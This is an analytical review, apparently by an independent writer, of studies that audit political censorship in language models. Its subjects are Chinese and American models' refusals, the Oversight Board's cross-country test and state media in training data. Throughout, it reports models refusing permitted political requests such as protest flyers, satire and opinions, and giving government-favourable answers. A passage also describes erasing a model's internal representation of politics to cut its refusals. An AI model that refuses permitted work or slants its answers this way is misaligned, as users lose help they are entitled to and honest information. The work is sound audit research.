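The accuracy results are less uniform. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to identify her as a journalist and mention her arrest. Only Ernie Bot and DeepSeek did significantly worse than GPT-3.5, while BaiChuan and ChatGLM did slightly better than GPT-4. But the inaccuracy rates appear to include refusals in the denominator, so a model that refuses 60% of questions can be wrong on at most 40%. If so, about 21% of the answers BaiChuan gave were completely inaccurate.

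The inaccurate answers fell into three patterns. Some disputed the question, such as a reply that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others avoided the main point, as when a model described internet censorship as lawful management of the internet and left out the Great Firewall. The rest were invented, such as a description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. The first two patterns look like results of political training. The third could come from a gap in the training text, since models often make things up about people who rarely appear in it.

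Pan and Xu also report that the Chinese models gave shorter answers, even after they removed the refusals. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ChatGLM and DeepSeek both wrote more than GPT-4 on average in that comparison, and much of the overall gap comes from GPT-4o, whose answers ran to nearly 1,000 characters.

### Testing the rival explanations

Pan and Xu ran three tests to see whether something other than government regulation could explain the difference in refusals.

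If gaps and slants in Chinese-language training text caused the refusals, the same model should refuse more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The language of the question is therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference between Chinese and American models.

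It does not rule out differences in training text more broadly, because what a model learns in one language can affect its answers in another. A Chinese developer may also choose different English text from an American one. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites research in which DeepSeek-R1's political refusals persisted across languages and passed to models trained on its output. The paper attributes the refusals to the developer's choices in training or alignment, but persistence across languages alone can't show whether those choices were deliberate or accidental.

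Some of Pan and Xu's questions are also blunter in English than in Chinese. The one about 1989 refers to "the June Fourth incident" in Chinese but to the "protests and massacre" in English. Another refers to "internet commentators" in Chinese but in English to the "50 Cent Party", a mocking name for people paid to post in favour of the government. The blunter wording could raise refusals in English and make the language gap look smaller than it is. Most of the other pairs match closely, so the effect is probably modest, but an auditor repeating the test should have someone translate the questions back to check that they match.

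The 30 less sensitive questions tested whether weaker technology, different customers or a general tendency to refuse could explain the gap between Chinese and American models. Any of these should affect answers about the Charity Law about as much as answers about a dissident. But the gap shrank sharply on the less sensitive questions, and DeepSeek, for example, wrote longer answers to them than GPT-3.5 did. General weakness therefore can't account for the main result.

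This test is less useful for ruling out ignorance, because of the check on Baidu. If a censored search engine returns plenty of information on a subject, Chinese training text probably covers it well too. The 30 questions are therefore easier for a model trained on the Chinese web, as well as politically safer. A model that had never learned to avoid politics, but was trained on very little text about dissidents, would produce much the same pattern. The test also doesn't rule out general risk aversion, since the 30 subjects tend to be less heated as well as less restricted.

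Pan and Xu's method of counting refusals adds to the difficulty because it can include admissions of ignorance. They searched for short responses containing phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot", but also "I do not know" and "I do not have", so a model that admitted it had no information about a village protest could count as refusing. Pan and Xu report over 90% agreement between their keywords and human judgments of non-response, but an admission of ignorance is also a non-response, so this figure doesn't show how well the keywords identify refusals. Their data are public, so it would be easy to improve the count by separating admissions of ignorance from other refusals.

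The last test compares models released before and after the Interim Measures. ChatGLM, which predates the Measures, refused far less than the three Chinese models released afterwards, while American models changed little over the same period. This pattern is consistent with the Measures causing the refusals, but it depends on a single early model, and Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low rate. Even before the Measures existed, ChatGLM refused about 10 percentage points more than GPT-3.5, which may be due to older Chinese rules on online content, its training text, or both.

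GLM 5.2, a later descendant of ChatGLM, gives some support to the developer explanation. It was the exception among the Chinese models in *InfoOps Bench*, three years after the Measures took effect. If timing were decisive, it should have behaved like DeepSeek. But the test was entirely in English, and another GLM model has refused to answer some questions in Chinese that it answered in English, so GLM 5.2 may be less of an exception in Chinese.

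Pan and Xu say they are not claiming causation, and they accept that training data and engineering choices may contribute. They still conclude that their main conjecture, that companies intentionally restrict sensitive answers to satisfy the government, "remains valid". The conjecture is plausible, and for China it is probably a large part of the explanation. But the data show only that these Chinese models refused far more often than these American ones, and mainly on politically sensitive subjects.

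### What a comparison of developers can show

Pan and Xu's comparison covers few developers. The five American models all descend from the work of two companies, OpenAI and Meta. Running 100 conversations per model gives a precise refusal rate for each, but it doesn't increase the number of developers. If we treat the nine models as independent, only one of the 126 ways to label four of them "Chinese" picks out the four with the highest refusal rates, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. But the label "Chinese" covers a company's legal duties, training text, engineers and customers, and a comparison between countries can't separate their effects.

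Differences between developers in the same country are often more informative. BaiChuan refused almost twice as often as Ernie Bot, though both were Chinese models from 2023 released under the Measures. The law alone can't explain this difference, unless it imposed different duties on the two services. More likely reasons are how each company interpreted the vague rules, how much risk it accepted and how well its training worked.

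All nine models are now old, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to current products. The 2026 audits find that several newer models still refuse heavily on Chinese politics, but that Chinese developers differ widely. The refusals also remain concentrated on particular subjects. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, filter refusals came to only 0.08% of the Chinese providers' attempts, and the other models refused nothing. A model that refused questions about dissidents because it was strict about everything would have refused more of these financial tasks.

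### Moving and masking the politics

Yadav and colleagues tried to build the controls into the questions. Their dataset, Politically Sensitive Prompts (PSP), contains 3,600 prompts. Half come from tweets that X removed or withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia. The other half come from a public collection of prompts that are sensitive in China. A language model adapted the themes of that collection to the United States, France, Russia, Italy and Israel. One of the resulting prompts is a request for a plan to help American protesters regroup if the police arrest their leaders.

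Asking about the same theme in different countries tests whether a model reacts to the country or to the subject. Across the seven models, refusals were most common for prompts about China and Russia and least common for those about the United States and France. Yadav and colleagues still conclude that refusals "do not differ across countries", apparently because a model that refused often for one country also did so for the others. Only the difference in refusal rates between countries is evidence about whether the target country matters.

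The moved prompts are also less well matched than Liu and colleagues'. A language model rewrote each one, so the wording changed along with the country, and some themes, such as Tibetan independence, have no obvious equivalent in a country like Italy. The rewritten prompts might also be harsher for Russia than for France, and differences in refusals would then reflect that harshness.

Each masked prompt asks the model only whether it can answer questions about the original prompt's topics. The susceptibility score, S = 1 − R<sub>c</sub>/R<sub>r</sub>, is the proportion by which the refusal rate falls from the original prompts (R<sub>r</sub>) to the masked ones (R<sub>c</sub>). A fall from 60% to 15% and a fall from 4% to 1% both score 0.75, so the score is of little use without both rates.

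| Model | R<sub>r</sub> (original) | R<sub>c</sub> (masked) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled) | 25.8% | 11.8% | 0.54 |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% | 0.90 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% | 0.66 |

The masked prompt is a doubtful test of censorship. It removes the task and keeps the subject, so a model that refuses to draft a protest plan but agrees to discuss protests may have refused because of the plan rather than the politics. Agreement is also weak evidence, since a model can offer to answer questions about Tibet and then refuse the first one. A cleaner design would keep the task and replace the political subject, for example by asking for the same regrouping plan for the organisers of a charity run.

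Yadav and colleagues' two accounts of what signals censorship also lead to opposite rankings. The distilled DeepSeek model and Llama 3.1 8B, which have the lowest scores, rank worst if the sign is refusals that survive masking, but Llama 3.3 70B ranks worst if the sign is a fall in refusals, because its refusals almost disappeared. An auditor has to choose one interpretation before looking at the data.

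The figure for Llama 3.1 8B is also fragile because 87% of its replies to the masked prompts were failures, meaning that they were irrelevant, nonsensical or repeated the question. Yadav and colleagues left failures out of the rate, so the 26.7% describes only the remaining 13% of replies. If failures were included, the model's refusal rate on the masked prompts would be 3.5%, lower than Qwen's, and its score would rise from 0.58 to about 0.95. The conclusion that it "actively" applies censorship therefore depends on whether failures are counted.

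The scores also exclude partial refusals. Llama 3.3 70B has the best score in the table, but its partial refusals rose from 9% on the original prompts to 20% on the masked ones.

The DeepSeek entry also needs care because the model is not the full R1. DeepSeek made it by further training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on text written by R1. This makes it a poor example of a Chinese model but a useful comparison with the original Llama. After the extra training, refusals of masked prompts rose from 0.9% to 11.8%, while refusals of the original prompts fell. That is consistent with the research on R1 passing its political refusals to other models, though one pair of models isn't enough to tell which part of the extra training was responsible. The distilled model also seems to have written the PSP prompts, which could have made them easier or harder for it than for the other models.

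Finally, Yadav and colleagues tried to remove the internal representation of politics from two small models. They recorded each model's internal numbers as it processed 150 political prompts and 150 harmful prompts about non-political taboos, and found the pattern that separated the two groups. They then used a method called LEACE to erase that pattern, so that a simple classifier could no longer tell the political prompts from the others. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of the original prompts fell from 63% to 15%, and OLMo's from 21% to 9%.

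Unlike masking, erasure leaves the prompt's wording alone, so the requested task does not change. But it requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide. The fall in refusals suggests that both models were reacting partly to politics, but erasure may also have damaged other parts of the models. When Yadav and colleagues applied it to LlamaGuard 3, a model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe, the model stopped producing usable output. Erasing an unrelated concept of similar size, such as sport, would show how much of the fall comes from damage alone.

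## Varying the country being criticised

When an auditor compares developers, everything about the model changes at once. The auditor can instead keep the model and the wording fixed and change only the government being criticised. If the model then refuses more often for some countries, its general strictness can't be the reason.

The Oversight Board ran a large test of this kind in March 2026 and published it in July. The ten commercial models it tested were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise the authorities in countries that punish such criticism as in countries that don't. The gap is real, but speech laws may not cause it, because the same countries are also authoritarian and dangerous for protesters.

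### The test

The models came from six companies: Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic), DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek), Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (Google), GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini (OpenAI), Grok 4 Fast (xAI) and Llama 4 Maverick (Meta). These are the Board's short names, and some refer to a later version; "Claude Sonnet 4", for example, is Sonnet 4.5.

The Board compared five restrictive jurisdictions (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five permissive ones (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each jurisdiction, it asked about four targets: a named leader, a high office such as the presidency, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general.

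Seven templates covered three tasks. Two templates were requests for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three were yes-or-no opinion questions about whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The last two were requests for an argument that violence against the target was justified and for a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

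The Board sent every combination five times, for a total of 14,000 requests. Of these, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses. All the prompts were in English and came from an Australian address. The optional cloud filters were off, so the results describe the models themselves more than the chatbots that companies build on them.

The Board counted some responses as refusals even though they didn't decline the request. These included flyers that praised the target or were neutral about it, limericks that mentioned no negative trait or action, and opinions that gave both sides roughly equal space without answering yes or no. Other auditors might call those opinions hedges. When the request was to justify violence, a reply that violence can't be justified also counted as a refusal.

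To apply these criteria, reviewers labelled 1,090 responses by hand, and the Board used the labels to tune seven automatic classifiers, one for each template. It then checked the classifiers against 390 other responses, each labelled independently by two reviewers. The classifiers matched the reviewers' final labels on 380 of them (97%), with five errors in each direction, a rate too low to produce a gap of 20 percentage points.

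### Results by task and by model

| Task | Refused, permissive | Refused, restrictive | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flyers and satirical poems | 14% | 34% | 8.63 (2.75 to 27.10) |
| Opinions | 41% | 41% | 0.88 (0.43 to 1.80) |
| Violent content | 94% | 92% | 1.25 (0.94 to 1.64) |

An odds ratio compares the number of refusals per fulfilled request in the two groups. The raw rates for flyers and poems give a ratio of about 3.2. The Board's regression produces 8.63 because it gives each model its own baseline, while the raw rates mix models that never refuse with others that refuse about half the time. The interval is very wide, mainly because there are only ten jurisdictions.

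Within this task, most models refused requests for flyers more often than requests for poems. That makes sense if they are reacting to protest as well as criticism, since a flyer, unlike a limerick, helps bring people onto the street.

Whether a model answered opinion questions depended more on its developer than on the country being criticised. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash declined most of these questions, while Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and both DeepSeek models answered nearly all of them. Unusually, Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer and poem but seldom gave a yes or no answer.

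The violent requests provide little evidence about the effect of the country being criticised, because most models refused almost all of them. The two percentages may also be swapped. The regression gives slightly higher odds of refusal for restrictive jurisdictions, and Grok 4 Fast, the only model with a clear gap, refused 89% of the violent requests about restrictive jurisdictions and 61% of those about permissive ones.

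The averages for flyers and poems conceal large differences between models.

| Model | Refused, permissive | Refused, restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Judging from the overall averages, the other two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, together refused about two thirds of the requests about restrictive jurisdictions. Both also refused many of the requests about permissive ones.

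Three of the ten models therefore show no country effect. GPT-5.2 seems generally risk-averse, since it refused about a quarter of the requests in both groups. The two Gemini models are the most informative pair, because Google faces the same laws and reputational risks for both, and they probably share much of their training text. Yet only Gemini 3 Pro treated restrictive jurisdictions differently, which a company-wide legal policy would not easily explain. Differences in post-training seem a more likely cause, though only Google could confirm this.

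### The same refusal rate with opposite opinions

Gemini 3 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 each refused 30% of the requests for critical material about restrictive jurisdictions. Llama and DeepSeek-R1 still produced very different opinions, a difference that an audit would miss if it measured only refusal rates.

The Board coded an opinion as favourable if the model answered that the target had done a good job, that the user should support it, or that there were no good reasons to protest against it. 84% of DeepSeek-R1's 56 answers about the Chinese authorities were favourable, as were all 60 of DeepSeek-V3's. Llama never advised a user to support the authorities of a restrictive jurisdiction, and its reasoning nearly always mentioned human rights.

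However, in all five restrictive jurisdictions, Llama's answers gave no good reasons to protest against various authorities. These answers may have had little to do with approval of those governments. Across all the models, the reasoning mentioned "risk" in 133 of the 232 answers (57%) that advised against protest in restrictive jurisdictions, compared with 18 of 145 (12%) in permissive ones.

Caution would produce this combination. A model trained to protect users has a reason to withhold the flyer and advise against the protest, but none to recommend supporting the government. The caution need not be legal, because laws against insulting a king cover harsh opinions as well as harsh flyers, and Llama gave harsh opinions freely. Its refusals seem to have more to do with protest than with what the law forbids people to say.

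DeepSeek-R1 never answered that there were good reasons to protest against a Chinese target, which legal caution could explain. But judging from the totals, about three quarters of its other answers about China were also favourable. Ideological alignment describes these answers better than caution does, because the questions were only about whether the authorities have done well or deserve support, and a critical answer would not encourage anyone to protest.

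DeepSeek-R1 didn't favour restrictive governments in general. Its favourable rate was 67% for Cambodia, a close partner of China, but only 2% for Turkey. A model that deferred to any government with an insult law would have had a higher favourable rate for Turkey.

This evidence doesn't rule out a common cause for Llama's caution and DeepSeek-R1's ideological alignment. Compliance with Chinese rules during training could have produced DeepSeek-R1's opinions, even though the Board tested a copy running on Google's cloud, where those rules didn't apply.

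DeepSeek's opinions about China also can't explain its refusals about other countries. When DeepSeek-V3 declined to write a flyer against the Saudi government, it cited Saudi law, danger to the people involved and norms against interference in sovereign states. The first two reasons sound like caution, but the third sounds more like Chinese foreign policy. If we took these reasons at face value, we would have to count the refusal as both cautious and ideological.

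Llama's answers also have a simpler possible explanation. It tended to answer no to both the support question and the protest question for restrictive jurisdictions, and yes to both for permissive ones. A model that had only learned to associate "no" with repressive governments and "yes" with democratic ones would give the same answers, even if it had no concern for the user's safety. Because the Board codes "no" as unfavourable on one question and favourable on the other, this association would look like a considered position. Reversing some of the users' questions, for example by asking whether to stay away from the protest, would help to rule this out.

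The count of answers that mention risk is crude as well. "Risk" can refer to a protester's arrest or to social disorder, which the Chinese government uses as an argument against protests. The count also does not represent all ten models equally, because those that refused most opinion questions contributed few answers. Most of the difference on protest comes from Llama and the two DeepSeek models, and most of the difference on support from Llama and Grok.

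Favourable rates also need to be compared across countries. Grok 4 Fast was negative about nearly every country, with favourable rates of 2% for China, 2% for Chile and 3% for the United States. Its low rate for China therefore does not show particular hostility to China. Its 49% favourable rate for Taiwan stands out.

### Where the protest takes place

The Board presents its results as evidence that speech restrictions are crossing borders. Its example is a group in Brisbane that can't get help with materials for a protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia. But the prompts described a slightly different situation.

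The flyer template begins "There is a protest in" and then names the jurisdiction, so in the request about the Thai king, the protest is in Thailand. The request came from an address in Australia, but a model normally sees only the text of a request. The most likely reading of that text is that someone will hand out the flyer in Thailand, where doing so could lead to prison.

A refusal on those grounds may still be excessive, but it is a different problem from refusing an Australian who wants to protest in Australia. The protest opinion template has the same difficulty, because a warning about risk is reasonable advice to someone thinking of joining a protest in Riyadh.

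The limericks are a better test of the cross-border claim than the flyers, because their template mentions no protest and doesn't imply that anyone will recite the poem in the country concerned. The Board's main figures combine the two, so an auditor who cares about extraterritorial effects should analyse them separately.

### Speech laws, authoritarian rule and danger

Even with a perfect prompt, the choice of countries would limit what the audit can show. The Board wanted to measure the effect of enforced laws against criticising the authorities. As a proxy for enforcement, it used free-expression scores from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom. Freedom House classes all five restrictive jurisdictions as "not free" and all five permissive ones as "free".

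The sample therefore contains no free country that enforces an insult law and no authoritarian country that tolerates insults. Journalists and human rights groups also describe free and authoritarian countries differently, so the training text differs. Because these differences always occur together in the data, no statistical adjustment can separate their effects.

The Board dealt with one possible confound, deference to kings in general, by including monarchies in both groups. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer against King Charles III, so such deference can't explain their refusals to criticise the king of Thailand.

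Individual countries fit the legal explanation less well than the averages do. China had the highest refusal rate, which Calvert put at 45%. The New Humanitarian reported in July 2026 that Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia made up the rest of the top four. Taiwan came fifth, ahead of Turkey, even though Turkey actively enforces its insult law and Taiwan is one of the permissive jurisdictions.

The refusals don't follow the severity of the punishment either. Cambodia's lèse-majesté law carries one to five years in prison, while Saudi courts have imposed sentences of decades for critical social media posts. Yet Llama refused all five flyers against Cambodia's king and only one of the five against the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. Gemini 3 Pro refused all five against Cambodia's king and four of the five against bin Salman, but wrote all five against President Erdoğan.

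These models may have learned to associate particular rulers with particular warnings. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned criminal penalties or lèse-majesté in almost all of its responses about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs. This shows that the model had learned the association, though it can't establish why the model refused.

### Taiwan, and an error in the figures

The ten models refused an average of 23.5% of requests for flyers and poems about Taiwan, compared with about 11% for the other four permissive jurisdictions. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other four. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% and 7.5%, respectively.

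Six rows in the Board's table of refusal rates for Taiwan appear to have the wrong labels. The table lists Gemini 3 Flash as refusing 25% of the requests about Taiwan, but according to the text, this model refused none of the requests for critical material. Averaging that row over all five permissive jurisdictions, (4 × 2.6% + 25%) / 5, gives 7.1%, which matches the 7% reported in the text for DeepSeek-V3. The same check suggests the following corrections.

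| Label in the Board's table | Model it appears to describe | Other four permissive | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.2% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.6% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.2 | 22.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 mini | 28.2% | 42.5% |

The figures in the text are the ones to use. A reader who trusted the labels instead would wrongly conclude that DeepSeek-R1 never refused to criticise Taiwan's authorities and that DeepSeek-V3 rarely did.

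With the labels corrected, DeepSeek-V3 refused a quarter of these requests. A request that treats Taiwan as a jurisdiction with its own president conflicts with the official Chinese position, so a Chinese developer may have trained the model to avoid the subject altogether. This could explain why a model that favours Beijing would refuse these requests even though Beijing has no objection to criticism of Taiwan's president.

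Anthropic is under no such pressure, so Claude's refusals need another explanation. General risk aversion may be the cause, since Taiwan's status is one of the most contested subjects in international politics. If so, it might also account for some of the refusals about China. The Taiwan result shows that models can refuse more often for a country without such speech laws, though it doesn't rule out that these laws have an effect.

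### "Censorship by proxy"

The Board calls the pattern it found "censorship-by-proxy". In media law, the phrase usually describes a government getting a private company to suppress speech on its behalf. The Board uses it more broadly, for the opaque spread of speech restrictions beyond the places where they apply, "whether intentional or not" and even if no government asked for it.

Defined that way, the term describes an effect without specifying its cause. The Board says it cannot determine the causes, but lists several candidates, including biases in training data, side effects of post-training and company decisions about legal risk. It also suggests that weak, irregular differences probably come from training text and consistent ones from post-training. That is a reasonable guess, but a model can also consistently repeat a warning that is very common in its training text.

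Board members have since differed in emphasis. Suzor writes in *An Export We Don’t Want* that inadequate due diligence, rather than deliberate censorship, could explain many of the effects. The Board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, was less cautious in an interview for Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, describing "extended censorship by proxy that goes across borders". The data support Suzor's explanation better.

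Outside commentators have mostly accepted the findings and disagreed little about the method. Engadget was more sceptical about the Board itself, pointing out that it wants to extend its influence to AI companies, relies on Meta for funding and has no power over the companies whose models it tested. The Board says that the money comes through an irrevocable trust and that Meta had no role in the research. Meta's Llama was also among the models with the largest gaps, so the results show no obvious favouritism.

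Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI models can’t hallucinate away Chinese censorship*, reported that Meta declined to comment and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond. Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, reported the same on the day of publication. This is a pity, because the companies could answer some of the questions fairly easily. Google, for instance, presumably knows whether anyone trained Gemini 3 Pro to avoid lèse-majesté.

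### A closer comparison for American models

Liu and colleagues' matched requests avoid several of these problems because they differ only in setting. Three of the four American models in that experiment (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) are newer than the ones the Board tested, and the fourth, GPT-4o, is older.

When the requests were set in China, the American models refused about two thirds of those to organise people against the government and about a quarter of those to organise people in support of it. These fractions are estimates derived from the published rates and regression. The models refused almost none of the requests for solitary research or writing, even when the user opposed the government.

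These models helped write criticism of the Chinese government but refused to help people organise, especially against the government, the kind of organising that would put a person in China in most danger. A model protecting the government's image would have refused some of the critical writing too. The models refused almost no requests about invented towns or foreign democracies, and the American models were no more reluctant to help organise a charity book drive than to help someone research one alone, so a general reluctance to help people organise can't explain the result.

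This looks like the kind of caution Llama seemed to show. But as in the Board's flyer requests, the activity takes place in the country whose government is under discussion, so a refusal could come from concern for the user, from Chinese law or from warnings in the training text. Liu and colleagues say their design can't identify why the sensitivity to China arose.

### Better contrasts

An auditor could learn more by choosing countries where legal caution and ideological alignment would lead a model to respond differently. Several free countries enforce insult laws. Spain's penal code protects the crown, and Spanish courts fined the rapper Pablo Hasél for insulting it and sentenced him to prison for glorifying terrorism. In Poland, prosecutors charged the writer Jakub Żulczyk in 2021 for calling the president a moron, though a court dismissed the case the following year.

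A request to satirise the king of Spain is closely comparable to one about the king of the United Kingdom. Both are constitutional monarchs in free countries, but only Spain has recently enforced a law against insulting the crown. If models refuse more often for Spain, the law is a plausible reason. If they treat the two kings alike, authoritarian rule or danger becomes the better explanation for the Board's results. Equal treatment wouldn't rule out legal caution, though, because the Spanish penalties are much milder than the Thai ones and the models may know less about them.

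Comparing targets within one country takes even less work. Thailand's lèse-majesté law protects the king but not the prime minister. A model reacting to that law should refuse to criticise the king and agree to criticise the prime minister, while a model reacting to authoritarian rule should treat them much the same. The contrast isn't perfect, because other Thai laws, such as the one on sedition, can also be used against critics of the government. The Board already has responses about both the Thai king and the Thai government but did not analyse differences between types of target.

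An auditor could use invented countries to vary each condition separately. The prompt could state that insulting the president is legal or carries three years in prison, that the police leave protesters alone or beat them, and that elections are free or rigged. Eight versions would cover every combination. Because no training text exists about such a country, learned associations with particular rulers would not affect the results. But a model may be less careful about people it recognises as fictional, so the differences between versions would matter more than the overall rate.

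The simplest change is to move the protest. An auditor could ask for a flyer against the Thai king for a rally in Bangkok and then for the same flyer for a rally in Brisbane. Legal risk and physical danger are much lower in Brisbane, especially for people with no family in Thailand and no plans to visit. If a model writes the Brisbane flyer and refuses the Bangkok one, it is probably reacting to the danger or the law in Thailand. If it refuses both, the Board's claim that restrictions are crossing borders would have much better support than it has now.

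## Varying the language of the question

An auditor who asks one model the same question in English and in Chinese keeps the developer, the provider and the provider's legal duties fixed, so differences between companies can't explain a difference in the answers. But switching languages changes several other things besides the words.

A model answering in Chinese draws more on the Chinese text in its training data, much of which the Chinese state has written or censored. The language is also a clue to who is asking. A question in Thai probably comes from someone in Thailand, so a model trained to protect users has more reason to hold back than it does in English. Safety training probably varies by language too, and a model may refuse too much or too little in languages its developer neglected. A translation can also be blunter or gentler than the original, as some of Pan and Xu's questions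 were.

### State media in the training text

The most thorough work on training text is *State media control influences large language models*, which Waight, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026. In six linked studies, they followed Chinese state media from newspapers into training data and then into chatbots' answers.

The researchers began with two collections of Chinese articles. One held about 530,000 articles that party and commercial newspapers had printed on a directive from the central government, a type of article the researchers call scripted news. The other held nearly 200,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages.

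Of about 189 million Chinese documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) shared long strings of words with at least one of the state articles. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the term. Among documents about football or the weather, it was close to the average.

The matching rule seems sound. Waight and colleagues scored each pair of documents from 0 to 1 by how many five-word sequences they shared, and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two assistants read a sample of pairs scoring just above that threshold and judged that 86% and 95% of them, respectively, involved copying. Most matching documents contain a borrowed passage rather than a whole article, and only 12% come from a known government or news site. A developer who removed every such site from the dataset would therefore keep most of this text.

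A comparison with Chinese Wikipedia is less certain. The matched documents outnumber those from Wikipedia's own site by about 41 to 1, a ratio the researchers also quote in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text as they had for state media, the ratio was only 12 to 1. The 12 to 1 ratio is fairer, since people copy from Wikipedia too.

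OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models could reproduce text from state media. The researchers chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it completed the rest almost exactly. The five models completed between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases this way, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web text. They were very likely trained on state media, though a model that can reproduce a slogan may still generate arguments against it.

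### Adding state news to a model

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions:

- One read scripted news.
- Another read unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length.
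- The last read ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, excluding any that matched the state articles.

All three then received the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 questions about China with those of the original model, which had received only the post-training. When the questions were in Chinese, GPT-4o rated the answers of the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles as more favourable than the original's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change.

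After 64,000 documents, the version trained on ordinary web pages answered that China was an autocracy, as did the original model. The version trained on unscripted news called China a unitary socialist state with a hybrid system, and the version trained on scripted news called it a democracy.

The ordinary web pages are a control for the language itself, since training on any Chinese text might make a model's answers more favourable to China. These pages did make the answers more favourable, but Waight and colleagues found a larger effect from unscripted state media and the largest from scripted news, so learning more Chinese can't explain the whole effect. The unscripted articles are a control for subject matter. They covered similar events in the same years, so the gap between them and the scripted articles probably comes from the government's own wording. Neither control isolates the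 effect of deletion, because much of the ordinary web text had also passed through Chinese censorship.

The 80% figure doesn't apply to ChatGPT. A model is most influenced by the text it is trained on last, which in this experiment was the state articles. The model was also so weak in Chinese beforehand that a few thousand articles may have supplied much of its information about Chinese politics. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles are mixed with far more text.

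Still, nobody trained these versions of Llama to praise the Chinese government or to avoid criticising it. The researchers changed only the training text, and the order that shaped that text went to Chinese newspapers. An auditor who finds a pro-government slant in a model's Chinese answers therefore can't infer that its developer received an order or feared one.

Bladon and Bent trace geopolitical bias to post-training and treat the language of the prompt as amplifying it. Their result is compatible with this one, since bias can enter at either stage.

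### Chinese and English prompts to commercial models

If commercial models have learned from state media in the same way, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, one to a Chinese prompt and one to its English equivalent. The researchers had translated one answer in each pair so that both were in the same language, and the assistants did not know which answer came from the Chinese prompt. They judged that answer more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions.

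The other questions are a control. If Chinese answers generally sounded warmer, or if translation made them sound warmer, they would have won those comparisons too.

Waight and colleagues then used language models as judges for a larger set of 828 prompts about six countries. For questions about China, the judge chose the Chinese answer 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The judge showed no clear preference on questions about the United Kingdom or the United States. A fifth study found the same pattern when the prompts were real users' questions about Xi or the Communist Party.

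Legal caution could produce some of this. A model that inferred from a Chinese prompt that the user was in China might soften its criticism of Xi to keep that user out of trouble. But it would have less reason to be kinder to Russia and North Korea. For those two countries, the judge preferred the Chinese answer between 53.5% and 77.8% of the time, depending on the model and country. Training text explains this better, since Chinese state media usually portrays both governments as friends.

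The sixth study covered 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Hungary and Iceland, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. A country's own media therefore probably supplied much of the training text about its politics. The researchers asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language. The less press freedom a country had on the Reporters Without Borders index, the more the national-language answers favoured its government.

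The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so models do not simply praise every government in those languages. The pattern held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese.

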